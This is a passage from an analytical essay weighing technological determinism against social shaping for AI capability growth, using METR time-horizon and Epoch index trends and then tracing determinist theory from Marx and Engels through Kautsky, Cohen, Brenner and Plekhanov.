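# Whether AI capability trajectories are driven by technical momentum or shaped by social and political choices

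## What the dispute is about

Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its main rival, the social shaping of technology, holds that interests, institutions and choices determine which technologies people develop and in what form. The rival view has forerunners in the 1930s, such as the writer Lewis Mumford, but it emerged as a distinct position only from about the 1980s, as the philosopher Ibo van de Poel recounts in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*. It has since largely displaced determinism among philosophers of technology. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence because the best AI systems have improved quickly and fairly steadily for several years. Determinists about AI think physical constraints, economic incentives and competition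 fix the course of this progress whatever anyone decides. Their opponents think funders, governments and laboratories set the course through their decisions and could choose a different one.

The determinist view is probably the most common one outside universities. Van de Poel lists stock phrases that express it, such as "technological progress is inevitable". Politicians talk this way too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of US Senator Bernie Sanders, who in an October 2025 video lecture presented AI as a force acting on Americans from outside, with nobody in charge of it. Yet Sanders went on to propose a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy, so he evidently took the technology's arrival as given but its consequences as open. Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from using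 "inevitable" for both the arrival of a technology and its consequences.

### Measuring a capability trajectory

A capability trajectory is how the abilities of the best AI systems change over time. One of its main drivers is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable models of its day. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it.

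METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of the two measures that matter most here in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to work through a suite of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success, p, against the human time, t:

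p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants a and b differ from model to model. At p = 0.5 the exponent is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which log t equals a/b. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. A model also can't necessarily do everything a person does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

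Models have since outgrown the tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that the horizon had been doubling every four months, compared with the seven months that METR's 2025 paper found for the years since 2019.

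That rate is more reliable than any single horizon. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples of the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

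The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, giving more weight to harder benchmarks. The scale has no maximum and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single score means nothing on its own, but a ten-point gain should in principle be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In November 2026 the highest score was 174, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer.

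The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a rise of five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months.

They also share a weakness. Both depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so a steady line on either chart mainly shows steady progress on that kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee. In METR's update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

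### Four questions inside one word

A claim that a capability is inevitable may be about whether it arrives, when, in what form, or who can use it. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

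Perhaps some AI system was bound to do this eventually, since browsers have flaws and patches reveal them. The timing, 2026 rather than 2030, depended on how much money and computing power people had already put into AI. The system was a general-purpose model, though it might have been a narrow tool built for browser makers. Anyone with the hardware can use it because the developer chose to publish the weights. Someone could accept that the capability was inevitable and still think that the developer was free to withhold the weights and should have done so.

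People often use evidence about one question to answer another. Scaling laws are fitted equations that relate a model's error to its size, training data and computation. They are evidence about when a capability will arrive if spending continues, but not about who will get access to it.

### Who does the choosing

The claim that "nobody can stop it" also depends on whom the speaker has in mind. A person can resign or refuse to work on something. A firm can cancel a training run or decide not to release a model. A state can subsidise, license or forbid AI development, and several states can do so together by treaty.

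Researchers, firms and states differ greatly in how much their choices can affect AI development. A researcher who resigns can be replaced, and if one firm stops developing AI, its rivals can continue. A state can bind every firm on its territory, which matters more where there is more computing power. By the count of Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Only states acting together could bind every competitor, but joint action is the hardest to arrange. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's account, in which economic and military competition holds societies to a narrow path, applies most strongly to those who act alone.

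Suppose two firms are both ready to build the same system. Each can truthfully claim that its own refusal would change nothing, because the other would go ahead. But if both refused, nobody would build it. Their choices together determine whether the system is built, even though neither firm can stop it alone. It is therefore invalid to argue, as people very often do, that no choice could have stopped a system because no single firm could have.

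People can also shape technology by influencing the choices of others. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. *Technology and Society* traces the Manhattan Project back to this letter. On that account, their choice led a state to pursue a bomb that neither man could have built himself.

### What determinists and their opponents claim

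Van de Poel identifies two assumptions in technological determinism. The first is that technology develops by its own laws, with little room for human choice. The second is that its effect on society is deterministic. The dispute over AI's trajectory concerns the first assumption, so a person can reject determinism about AI's social effects and still be a determinist about how AI develops.

In his 1994 essay "Three Faces of Technological Determinism", the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of the term. The normative sense, according to StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism*, applies where efficiency and productivity have displaced political and ethical norms. Technology then seems to run by itself because people judge it only by how efficient and productive it is. In the nomological sense, laws of nature rather than social norms dictate how technology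 develops, and social practice follows. The third sense, unintended consequences, covers effects that nobody foresaw, as happened with the World Wide Web. *Technology and Society* notes that its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, expected it in 1999 to bring more harmony and understanding, and did not mention the scams and surveillance that also came.

Capability timelines fall under the nomological sense of technological determinism. If it holds strictly, the state of knowledge and the laws of nature determine what comes next and when, whatever a laboratory or parliament prefers. The normative sense can yield the same forecast, but only if people keep ranking efficiency above everything else. The unintended-consequences sense concerns what a capability does once it exists, so it is compatible with a timeline that somebody chose down to the month.

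Hardly anyone defends the strict nomological view of AI, but a looser version is much more common. It holds that nature fixes the order of discoveries and incentives lead people to do the work of making them. The start-up Mechanize published an essay along these lines in October 2025.

Social shaping has a strict version too. Van de Poel says it usually assumes that technology is a human product and open to choice, that different designs embed different values, and that people can shape new technologies according to their interests. In the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's model, rival social groups interpret a device differently, and the winning interpretation determines how the device develops from there. Van de Poel remarks that what is technically feasible at a given time has no independent place in this model. This is a serious gap for AI, because no coalition, however powerful, could have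 trained the models of 2026 on the computers of 1996.

Most of the defensible positions lie in between, and *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin) treats the two camps as ends of a continuum. Van de Poel himself favours co-evolution, the view that technology and society change each other and that some parts of a technology become very hard to alter, largely for organisational, economic and political reasons. *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) adds the idea of lock-in, where a few actors force later generations onto one technological path. Those actors had a choice, but the later generations face something close to determinism.

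### Fatalism and forecasting

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. Determinism is the weaker claim that an outcome follows from its causes, which can include human decisions. A determinist may think that a laboratory's decision to train a model was the predictable result of its incentives, and still accept that the model would not exist without some such decision. The claim that AI will advance "whatever anyone decides" is fatalism if taken literally, and it is false because people have to buy the hardware and train the models. The version worth debating is that incentives will lead enough people to make the same decision.

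A trend can be predictable and still depend on people's choices. A statistician can forecast the number of weddings next June quite well, although each one depends on a couple's decision to marry. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year could likewise reflect a law of the technology or a steady series of decisions to spend more. People have certainly kept making such decisions. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and somebody approved each purchase. Extending the trend gives a forecast that is conditional on people continuing to approve these purchases.

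### A test for whether a choice matters

A choice shapes the trajectory to the extent that a different choice would have changed whether or when a capability arrived, its form, or its availability. Applying this test requires identifying who made the choice and what the alternative was. It also requires estimating how everyone else would have responded to the alternative, which is the difficult part because nobody can observe that response.

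By 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record score of 174 on this index. By 19 November, the commentator Zvi had reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. If Anthropic had withheld its model, a publicly available model would apparently still have reached that score at about the same time. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's decision to release made little difference to the date, but much weaker evidence that a US government decision would have made little difference, because the government could have stopped both companies.

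In an invented case, Laboratory A is on course to build, in March 2030, a system that can carry out a year-long engineering project unaided. Its board decides the system is too risky and cancels the training run. Laboratory B, in another country, is two years behind and carries on as before. It finishes an equivalent system in March 2032 and sells it on the terms that A had planned.

A determinist will point out that the capability arrived anyway. The board's scruples changed who built it and when, but the demand that A declined to meet was still there for B. A defender of social shaping will reply that one board vote delayed a major capability by two years. Both descriptions are accurate. On the test, the choice delayed the capability by two years but did not affect whether it arrived, its form or its availability.

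How much two years matters depends on the pace of progress. At one doubling every four months, the task horizon grows 64-fold in two years, enough to go from 15-minute tasks to 16-hour ones. Two years of progress also adds 28 points on the ECI, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In that time, a legislature could pass a law, and a rival state could catch up.

The two sides have a substantive disagreement once A's cancellation changes what B does. If B had been learning from A's published methods, the cancellation would slow B down too, and the delay would be longer than two years. If A's customers and engineers moved to B, the delay could shrink to a few months. A determinist about AI expects the gap to close quickly in nearly every such case, even when a body much larger than one board makes the decision.

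## Engels and Kautsky on productive forces and politics

In 1890 Friedrich Engels made the determinist's prediction about governments, writing that a state can oppose economic development but will lose in any large nation. The prediction belongs to historical materialism, the theory of history that he and Karl Marx began developing in the 1840s. The theory depends on two terms. The productive forces are the tools, materials, knowledge and labour power used in production. The relations of production are the relations of ownership and control over those forces, such as a lord's power over serfs or an employer's over wage workers.

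Marx argued in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that people who acquire new productive forces change the way they earn their living, and with it all their social relations. The hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord", he wrote, and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. He put the theory in general form in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. In the preface, he argued that people enter into relations of production that do not depend on their will and that suit the stage their productive forces have reached. These relations form the economic structure of society, on which law, politics and ideas rest as a "superstructure". As the productive forces keep growing, the relations that used to help them grow eventually hold them back, and an era of social revolution follows. Marx added that new relations of production never replace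 old ones until the material conditions for them have matured.

The mill example is historically doubtful. The medieval historian Marc Bloch's work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect dues more easily at central water-mills. MacKenzie (1984) mentions this only in a footnote to *Marx and the Machine*. It is awkward for the whole theory, because in this case the lords' power came first and helped select the machine.

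### Was Marx a technological determinist?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, divides determinism much as van de Poel does, into the thesis that technology drives history and the thesis that technical change is autonomous. He adds that a full determinist has to hold both, since technology can't be the prime mover of society if society drives technical change.

Some Marxists did think that technology determines history. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, wrote in 1921 that the productive forces determine the form of society, and he equated those forces with technology. Marx also counted labour power among them, and he thought human labour was distinctive because it is conscious. Even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, plans a building before making it. In *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, Shaw (1979) defends the determinist reading of Marx but agrees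 about labour power, and concedes that Marx's view is really "productive-force determinism". MacKenzie thinks this concession is far more than a change of label, because it includes people's skills and purposes among the causes of history.

He is right that it rules out determinism by machines alone, but other kinds of determinism remain possible. If skills and knowledge accumulate in an order nobody can alter, history still follows a fixed course, and people's minds are part of what drives it.

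The stronger evidence concerns whether technology develops autonomously. MacKenzie reads Marx's one long discussion of machinery, in the first volume of *Capital*, as arguing that social relations shaped technology, rather than the reverse, when large-scale mechanised production arrived. Employers adopted machines that served their desire for profit and control over the work. MacKenzie concludes that a strong determinist reading of Marx is very hard to sustain unless his general statements contradict his detailed analysis.

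The critic Raymond Williams pointed out that "determine" can mean to compel, but also to set limits, as in the determination of a lease. If productive forces only set limits, a society with nothing better than hand-mills can't have factory capitalism, but it may be able to choose among several other forms. MacKenzie finds this reading attractive but admits that the meaning of a verb won't settle the matter.

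Shaw's objection to such readings is fair. The claim that changes in the productive forces explain changes in the relations of production runs through Marx's work from the 1840s to *Capital*, so the 1859 preface can't be dismissed as a slip. If Marx had thought only that everything affects everything else, he would have had no theory to defend. The two readings can be partly reconciled, because Marx probably did think that growing productive forces explain changes of ownership in the long run, but he gives much less support to the idea that technology develops by itself.

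### Engels on what a state can do

By 1890 younger Marxists were explaining everything by economics, and Engels was writing letters to correct them. When one correspondent asked whether production was the only determining factor in history or merely the foundation for others, Engels replied in *Engels to J. Bloch* (September 1890) that production is decisive "in the last instance" and that neither he nor Marx had ever claimed more. Constitutions, laws, theories and religious doctrines also influence historical struggles, and often mainly determine their form. He gave the example of Prussia, whose rise ultimately had economic causes. Nobody could seriously claim, he argued, that economic necessity determined which of North Germany's many small states would become the great power. Brandenburg did so partly because of its entanglement with Poland, and so with international politics. Engels admitted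 that he and Marx were partly to blame for the exaggeration, since they had stressed the economic side against opponents who denied it.

The same letter contains an account of how individual choices add up. Each person wants something different and gets in the others' way, and the result is an event that nobody intended. Engels compares this to the parallelogram of forces in mechanics, where several pushes on an object combine into one movement. Taken literally, the comparison says that the outcome R is the sum of all the individual wills:

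R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Removing one person's will, such as w₁, changes the outcome by exactly w₁. Engels likewise concludes that people's failure to get what they want is no reason to count their wills as zero.

But the arithmetic doesn't make R point in an economic direction. A thousand pushes in random directions would nearly cancel, and one strong organised push could then decide the result. Engels gets his economic determinism from a separate assumption, that circumstances which are "in the last instance economic" shape what each person wants. If so, the wills are correlated and their sum is predictable. The assumption is plausible for merchants deciding what to buy, but less so for a government, which can act on motives of its own and command many people at once.

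In *Engels to Conrad Schmidt* (October 1890), Engels explains the state as a product of the division of labour. Society needs certain public functions, and the people who perform them acquire their own interests and a degree of independence. He describes the same pattern in finance, even though finance as a whole depended on production. American railways were run for the stock-market operations of Jay Gould and the Vanderbilts, at the expense of their business as carriers.

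Engels says such a state can affect economic development in three ways. It can push in the same direction, which speeds development up. It can push against development, in which case the state, in every large nation of his day, is sure to break sooner or later. Or it can close some paths and open others, which he says ultimately amounts to either helping or opposing development.

The remark matters because redirection is the only case in which politics decides what develops and not just how fast. The reduction works if economic development has a single direction, because a state that closes a path leading that way opposes development and a state that opens one helps it. But suppose that two paths raise output about equally, and a government taxes one and subsidises the other. It hasn't opposed development, since output grows, and it hasn't merely hastened it, since the country ends up with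 different industries from those it would have had. This government fits only the case of redirection, which Engels wanted to reduce to the other two.

Engels gives a real example later in the letter. English law let people leave their property to anyone they liked, while French law restricted them. He doubts that anyone could trace every detail of this difference to economic causes, and he says that both rules considerably affect the economy through the distribution of wealth. Neither state collapsed because of its inheritance law. It would be strange to say that one state was opposing economic development and the other helping it, so in this case redirection doesn't reduce to either.

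Engels could answer that England and France were both capitalist, and that he meant capitalism by the direction. That would save his claim but make it very general. On this version, a state can't preserve feudalism in an industrial age, but it can still affect who owns what, which industries grow and how quickly.

Engels limits his claim that opposition fails to large nations and to his own time. In the past, he says, conquerors sometimes destroyed a local economy completely, whereas now the conquered often gain more in the long run than the conqueror. He also had a practical reason for taking political power seriously, asking why socialists were fighting for political rule if political power had no economic effects.

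### Technique, science and the long run

A third letter, *Engels to Borgius* (January 1894), comes closest of the three to a theory of technological development. Engels includes the whole technique of production and transport among the economic conditions that ultimately determine history. He argues that science depends more on technique than technique does on science, and that a technical need "helps science forward more than ten universities". He says that the need to control mountain streams in Italy gave rise to hydrostatics, and that people knew nothing sensible about electricity until they found it had technical uses.

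The electrical example is weak. Alessandro Volta built his battery in 1800 and Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, both well before there was an electrical power industry that could use them. Even if the example were sound, the argument would count against the idea that technology develops autonomously, because research would follow a society's needs, which depend partly on its wars, its laws and what its rich people want to buy. Engels himself lists tariffs, free trade and good or bad taxation among the ways the state acts on the economy.

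Engels also expects accidents to make history zigzag, more in the realm of ideas than in economic life. But the longer the period and the wider the field, the more closely history's average path parallels economic development. He applies the point to individuals too, with Napoleon as his example. The claim is sensible about averages, but it allows long departures from the trend, and Engels never says how long. A historian could check a prediction that politics can't hold back an economic change for more than ten years. But "in the last instance" sets no time limit, so a defender can always answer a counterexample by asking for more time.

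### Kautsky on tools and their consequences

Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy before the First World War, went further than Engels in putting technique first. His *Ethics and the Materialist Conception of History* (1906) argues that other animals find or use tools but only humans make tools for producing things, and that once they began to do so, technical progress became the foundation of all human development. In Kautsky's account, each technical advance is deliberate, but most of its effects are unintended because its inventors can't foresee them.

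He illustrates this with the first spear. A primate that lived on fruit and insects in the forest can now kill large animals. These live on the ground, mainly in open country, so it leaves the trees and then the forest. On the plains it meets cold nights and storms, and needs clothing, shelter and fire. It also finds grasses, which suggest cultivation as fruit trees could not, because they bear within weeks of planting. The makers of the spear were not trying to invent farming, but each discovery changes how people live and creates needs that lead to further discoveries, at an increasing pace.

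Kautsky says that the story is hypothetical and might have run the other way. A drying climate or an advancing glacier might have forced people onto the grassland first, and they would then have invented the spear because they needed it. He is content with either version, since both show how closely tools and ways of life are connected. But the two versions differ on the point in dispute, which is whether technique leads or responds to something else.

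Kautsky had stated the general theory ten years earlier in *The Aims and Limitations of the Materialist Conception of History* (1896), a reply to the English socialist Ernest Belfort Bax. He says there that economic development is in the last resort only the development of technique, by which he means successive inventions and discoveries. He argues that the mind does the inventing as the servant of economic conditions, which set the problems and supply the means of solving them. In his view, thinkers, artists, organisers and generals can affect the march of development and the form of the result, but not its direction.

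Two steps in this argument seem weak. The first is his assertion that a social problem can have only one solution. His argument depends on this, because if a problem had two workable solutions, the people who chose between them would also be choosing the direction of history. His only support for it is the claim that a problem's elements determine its solution. The second is his broad definition of "technique", which includes modern mathematics and the methods of chemical research. Counting more of intellectual life as technique makes it easier to show that technique drives history, but makes that conclusion less informative. Sayer (1987) quotes a critic who describes the opposite mistake of treating technique as prior to all human relations, which turns the materialist conception of history into a technological one.

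### The same plough in four societies

Kautsky did not always make that mistake. Later in his chapter in the *Ethics*, he considers the objection that if technique determined society, the same tools would not turn up in very different societies. He accepts that they do, and gives the example of peasants with ploughs.

On a river that floods, as in Egypt or Mesopotamia, no village can build dams alone. Many villages have to combine under officials or priests who know how to run the works, and who become a ruling class. Where peasants live near raiding nomads, they need defenders. Some peasants may take up arms for a living, they may pay one band of raiders to keep off the others, or the raiders may conquer them. Kautsky thinks a feudal nobility results in every case. Near a good harbour, trade and piracy make some townsmen rich, the peasants fall into debt, and slaves taken in war replace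 them on large plantations. Poor and inaccessible mountains have little worth stealing, so the old peasant democracy survives there, as it did in the Swiss cantons.

Kautsky concludes that technical conditions alone are not enough to explain a mode of production. The explanation must also include a people's geography, neighbours and existing institutions. When the Germanic tribes broke into the Roman Empire, for instance, they found a bureaucracy, towns and a Church, and built their own society partly from these.

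This is a large concession, because in the harbour case slaves replace free peasants "without any change being required in the tools", so the relations of production change while the means of production stay the same. But Kautsky is still a determinist and concedes nothing to free choice. He thinks technology is only the most important of several causes, which together fix the result. The nomad case illustrates this best, since the peasants can choose among three responses and get a nobility whichever they choose.

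### What Kautsky meant by "inevitable"

Kautsky writes in *The Class Struggle* (1892) that when socialists call the fall of private ownership inevitable, they mean that economic development will create conditions in which the exploited have to act, not that it will happen without anyone's help. In his view, people can speed up or slow this development and make its results more or less painful, but they can't stop or reverse it. The early workers who smashed machines failed for this reason, while trade unions succeeded because they worked within the development. Their successes even sped it up, because higher wages gave employers a motive to replace workers with machinery.

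In terms of the four questions in this dispute, Kautsky says that politics affects when and how a change comes, but not whether it does. He is not entirely consistent, because he also warns that the exploited would bring the revolution to a standstill if they patiently gave way, so enough people doing nothing could apparently stop it. He also allows for two outcomes when he says that the masses must either overthrow private property or sink into degradation. He was sure that they would not accept degradation, but this is a prediction about what people will do, and although it is perhaps reasonable, economic development alone doesn't establish it. He read the past in much the same way. According to Steenson's *Karl Kautsky, 1854-1938*, he saw the sequence of events in the French Revolution as the inevitable result of the French bourgeoisie's immaturity.

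In *The Road to Power* (1909), Kautsky answers critics who said that Marxists were inconsistent to call for action while believing in economic necessity. He says they have confused the will with free will. Human will drives every economic event, in his account, but that will is itself determined. A capitalist who doesn't seek profit and enlarge his capital will go under, so capitalists want to do both. Large firms absorb small ones because their owners energetically try to get rich. In his view, this also prepares the conditions for socialism, which none of the owners intends. Because economic necessity works through what people want, it doesn't make their will pointless.

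This answers fatalism quite well, but his argument against free will is weaker. Kautsky argues that if the will could shape economic development as it wished, there would be no line of historical development to discover, and scientific knowledge of society would be impossible. But a trend can be predictable and still depend on people's choices, as with the forecast of June weddings. Kautsky gives a similar example in the *Ethics*, that the number of marriages varies with the price of corn. He needed only this weaker kind of regularity to forecast a trend.

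### The Soviet test

Russia provided a hard test of these ideas within Kautsky's lifetime. In 1909 he thought that workers in Germany and England were strong enough to take over the state, but that economic conditions did not yet allow them to replace capitalist industry. Russia in 1917 was far less industrial than either country, and most of its people were peasants. When the Bolsheviks seized power there, Kautsky condemned them for trying to skip a stage of economic development. In *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918) he compared them to a pregnant woman who jumps about to shorten her pregnancy and gives birth too early to a child that can't live. In *Bolshevism at a Deadlock* (1930) he attacked Stalin's Five-Year Plan and the forced collectivisation of farms as political will imposed on a country that wasn't ready.

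Kautsky underestimated what a state could do to build industry. Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1937. State ownership came before the industry that was supposed to make it possible, reversing the order in Marx's preface. The government closed off private farming, held down consumption and moved labour and materials into heavy industry. This was the kind of redirection Engels had described, on an enormous scale. It also did far more damage than he expected from such policies, as millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33.

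Kautsky's position can be defended in two ways. First, the Soviet state developed little new technology. Its planners bought designs and advice from abroad, and they modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on one at Gary, Indiana. Russian industry had also been growing fast before 1914, so a different government would probably have built steelworks too. Political decisions affected when Russia acquired heavy industry, what kind it got and how much people suffered for it, but they had much less effect on what the world knew how to make. Second, Kautsky was mainly denying that force could produce socialism, which for him included democracy. He was right about this, because the Soviet Union never became a democracy.

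A third defence, that the state did collapse in 1991, is weaker than it sounds, because the collapse came more than sixty years after the first Five-Year Plan. If "in the long run" can mean sixty years, a government that will fail in the long run can still decide how two generations live.

### Cohen's reconstruction

Engels and Kautsky never explained exactly how productive forces could determine relations of production when those relations obviously affect the forces in turn. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered an explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978), which sets out Marx's theory as separate theses that critics could attack one at a time.

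The development thesis holds that productive forces tend to grow throughout history. Cohen derived it from three facts about people. They live in scarcity, so they have to work more than they would like. They are intelligent enough to think of improvements. And they are rational enough to adopt improvements and be reluctant to give them up. Cohen acknowledged gaps in the derivation. People care about things besides reducing toil, and a society doesn't automatically do what is rational for each of its members. He filled the gaps partly by appealing to the historical record, in which societies seldom replace their productive forces with worse ones.

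The primacy thesis holds that the level of the productive forces explains the nature of the relations of production. Cohen matches the two roughly by the size of the surplus, which is what a society produces beyond its producers' needs. Without a surplus, there can be no exploiting class. A modest surplus goes with slavery or serfdom, a larger one with capitalism, and a very large one would allow a society without classes. A given level of productive forces therefore suits only some relations. This match alone doesn't establish primacy, because the two could also stay matched if the relations kept the forces from growing. Cohen needs the development thesis to rule this out. If the forces keep growing, the relations must eventually change.

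The last element is functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flight easier. Cohen says that the same form of explanation holds for economic structures. In a sentence that MacKenzie quotes, he writes that a structure provides scope for the forces to develop and "obtains because it provides such scope". With R for a set of relations and G for growth in the productive forces, the explanation has this shape:

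(if R held, G would follow) → R comes to hold

The formula explains R by a fact that is already true before R exists, namely that R would promote growth at the current level of technique. It therefore doesn't require an effect to bring about its own cause, which would be impossible. With only hand tools, breaking up serfdom to set up factories would gain little, since there would be no machinery to put in them. Once steam engines exist, wage labour in factories would raise output a great deal, and Cohen holds that this fact helps explain why wage labour spreads.

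Cohen can thus accept everything Engels said about the influence of politics. Relations of production and states affect productive forces, and they last because of that effect. He can also explain Kautsky's "fetters" as relations that no longer promote growth and have therefore lost what kept them in place.

### Objections and replies

Jon Elster, a political theorist, objected in "Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory" (1982) that Cohen had described no mechanism. Biologists can explain birds' hollow bones by their usefulness for flight because natural selection favoured birds with lighter bones, which left more offspring. Elster saw no comparable general process in society. Without one, an apparent functional explanation may be a coincidence. If growing trade makes towns richer and also helps serfs escape from their lords, free labour will spread along with growth and may even add to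 it, but its effect on growth won't be the reason it spread.

Cohen replied that one can have good reason to believe a functional explanation before knowing how it works. Naturalists before Darwin had plenty of evidence that animals have certain organs because those organs are useful, though they had the wrong mechanism or none. He also pointed out that several mechanisms could underlie a functional explanation. For example, firms in an industry may grow because large plants are cheaper to run. Their managers might have worked this out, or the firms might have expanded for some foolish reason and survived while smaller competitors closed.

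The reply shows that Cohen's kind of explanation is legitimate, but it does less to show that this particular explanation is true. The naturalists had thousands of species to compare, while historians have only a handful of transitions between economic systems, many of them connected, so a missing mechanism is a much more serious gap for historians.

The historian Robert Brenner attacked the development thesis. His "Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe" (1976) starts from the fall in population after the Black Death. Labour became scarce across Europe and farming techniques were broadly similar, yet serfdom declined in the west while lords east of the Elbe later imposed a harsher form of it. Brenner explains the difference by how well peasants and lords had organised against each other. He also denies that people in feudal societies had much reason to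 improve production. Peasants who held land could feed themselves and were better off avoiding risk. Lords could increase their income by taking more from the peasants or seizing more land. Producers had good reason to keep cutting costs only when they had to compete in a market to keep their land, as English tenant farmers did.

On this view, capitalist property relations produce steady technical progress, so that progress can't explain how those relations arose. Against the Current (1988) applies the same argument to a longer span of history. Technology did not advance for centuries among hunter-gatherers, advanced only at certain points under feudalism, and has advanced continuously under capitalism, so something about these societies must explain the difference.

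Cohen's theory allows for part of this. He expects relations of production to affect growth, because he explains them by that effect, and he accepts that the tendency to grow can be weak or blocked for long periods. He can also say that capitalism lasted and spread because it was productive, however it began. But this last answer is a large concession. If capitalism began as the accidental result of a struggle between English landlords and peasants, the productive forces explain its later success but not its origin, and a different outcome to the struggle might have delayed modern industry for a very long time. Brenner's comparison is the best evidence against the primacy thesis, because similar techniques and a similar shock led to opposite results.

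Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright made a different criticism in "Rationality and Class Struggle" (1980). Even if the existing relations hold production back and a class would gain by replacing them, it still needs organisation, resources and allies to win. An interest in change doesn't provide these, and the old order may be good at keeping the class divided. Shaw had already written that history favours the class with both an interest in the new relations and the capacity to bring them about. But for the productive forces to determine the outcome, their growth must also supply that capacity, and it is not clear why it should.

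Cohen's answer, in his book, was that nearly everyone has a stake in thriving production, so a class that can deliver it attracts allies from other classes, while a class presiding over stagnation loses them. This must often be true. But it assumes that potential allies can tell in advance who would deliver, and that those in power can't buy them off or frighten them. It also doesn't explain how long a class with less to offer can hold on. East of the Elbe, such a class held on for several centuries. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, and Russia did so in 1861.

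## Plekhanov on whether individuals can be replaced

In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov asked how much individuals can matter if the growth of the productive forces decides the course of history. He answered that they can change when and how things happen but not the general trend, largely because someone else would have taken their place. Napoleon's career, for example, may have helped to set the date of a major economic change, since Prussia began to abolish serfdom a year after he defeated its army at Jena in 1806.

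Plekhanov was joining an old debate about whether individuals or general causes shape history. Most eighteenth-century writers credited the conscious acts of individuals. The Abbé de Mably, for instance, believed that Lycurgus had made the Spartans despise wealth. French historians of the 1820s, such as François Mignet, instead explained the French Revolution almost entirely by general causes. The critic Sainte-Beuve objected in 1826 that enough small accidents, such as a brick falling on Robespierre or a bullet hitting Bonaparte, could have reversed the outcome. Plekhanov thought that each side was partly right.

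### General, particular and individual causes

Plekhanov sorts the causes of history into three kinds. The general cause is the development of the productive forces, which in the long run determines how social relations change. Particular causes are the historical circumstances in which a nation develops. Individual causes are the personal qualities of public figures and other accidents. In his view, the first two set the trend and limit what individuals can do, while individual causes give events their distinctive features.

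He also claims that a nation's circumstances ultimately come from the growth of productive forces in other nations, which would leave only one basic cause. That can't be the whole truth, because a nation's circumstances include its rivers, harbours and mountains. Kautsky needed these to explain why peasants with the same plough lived in such different societies.

Plekhanov uses "accident" to mean an event whose causes lie outside the development under study, and which happens where two separate processes meet. The arrival of Europeans was an accident in the history of Mexico and Peru, because nothing in those countries' own development led to it, but not in the history of Europe. Since accidents in this sense have causes, he concludes that they don't rule out a science of history. He is right, but an accident that historians can explain may still have enormous effects, as the arrival of Europeans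 did.

### Pompadour, Soubise and Buturlin

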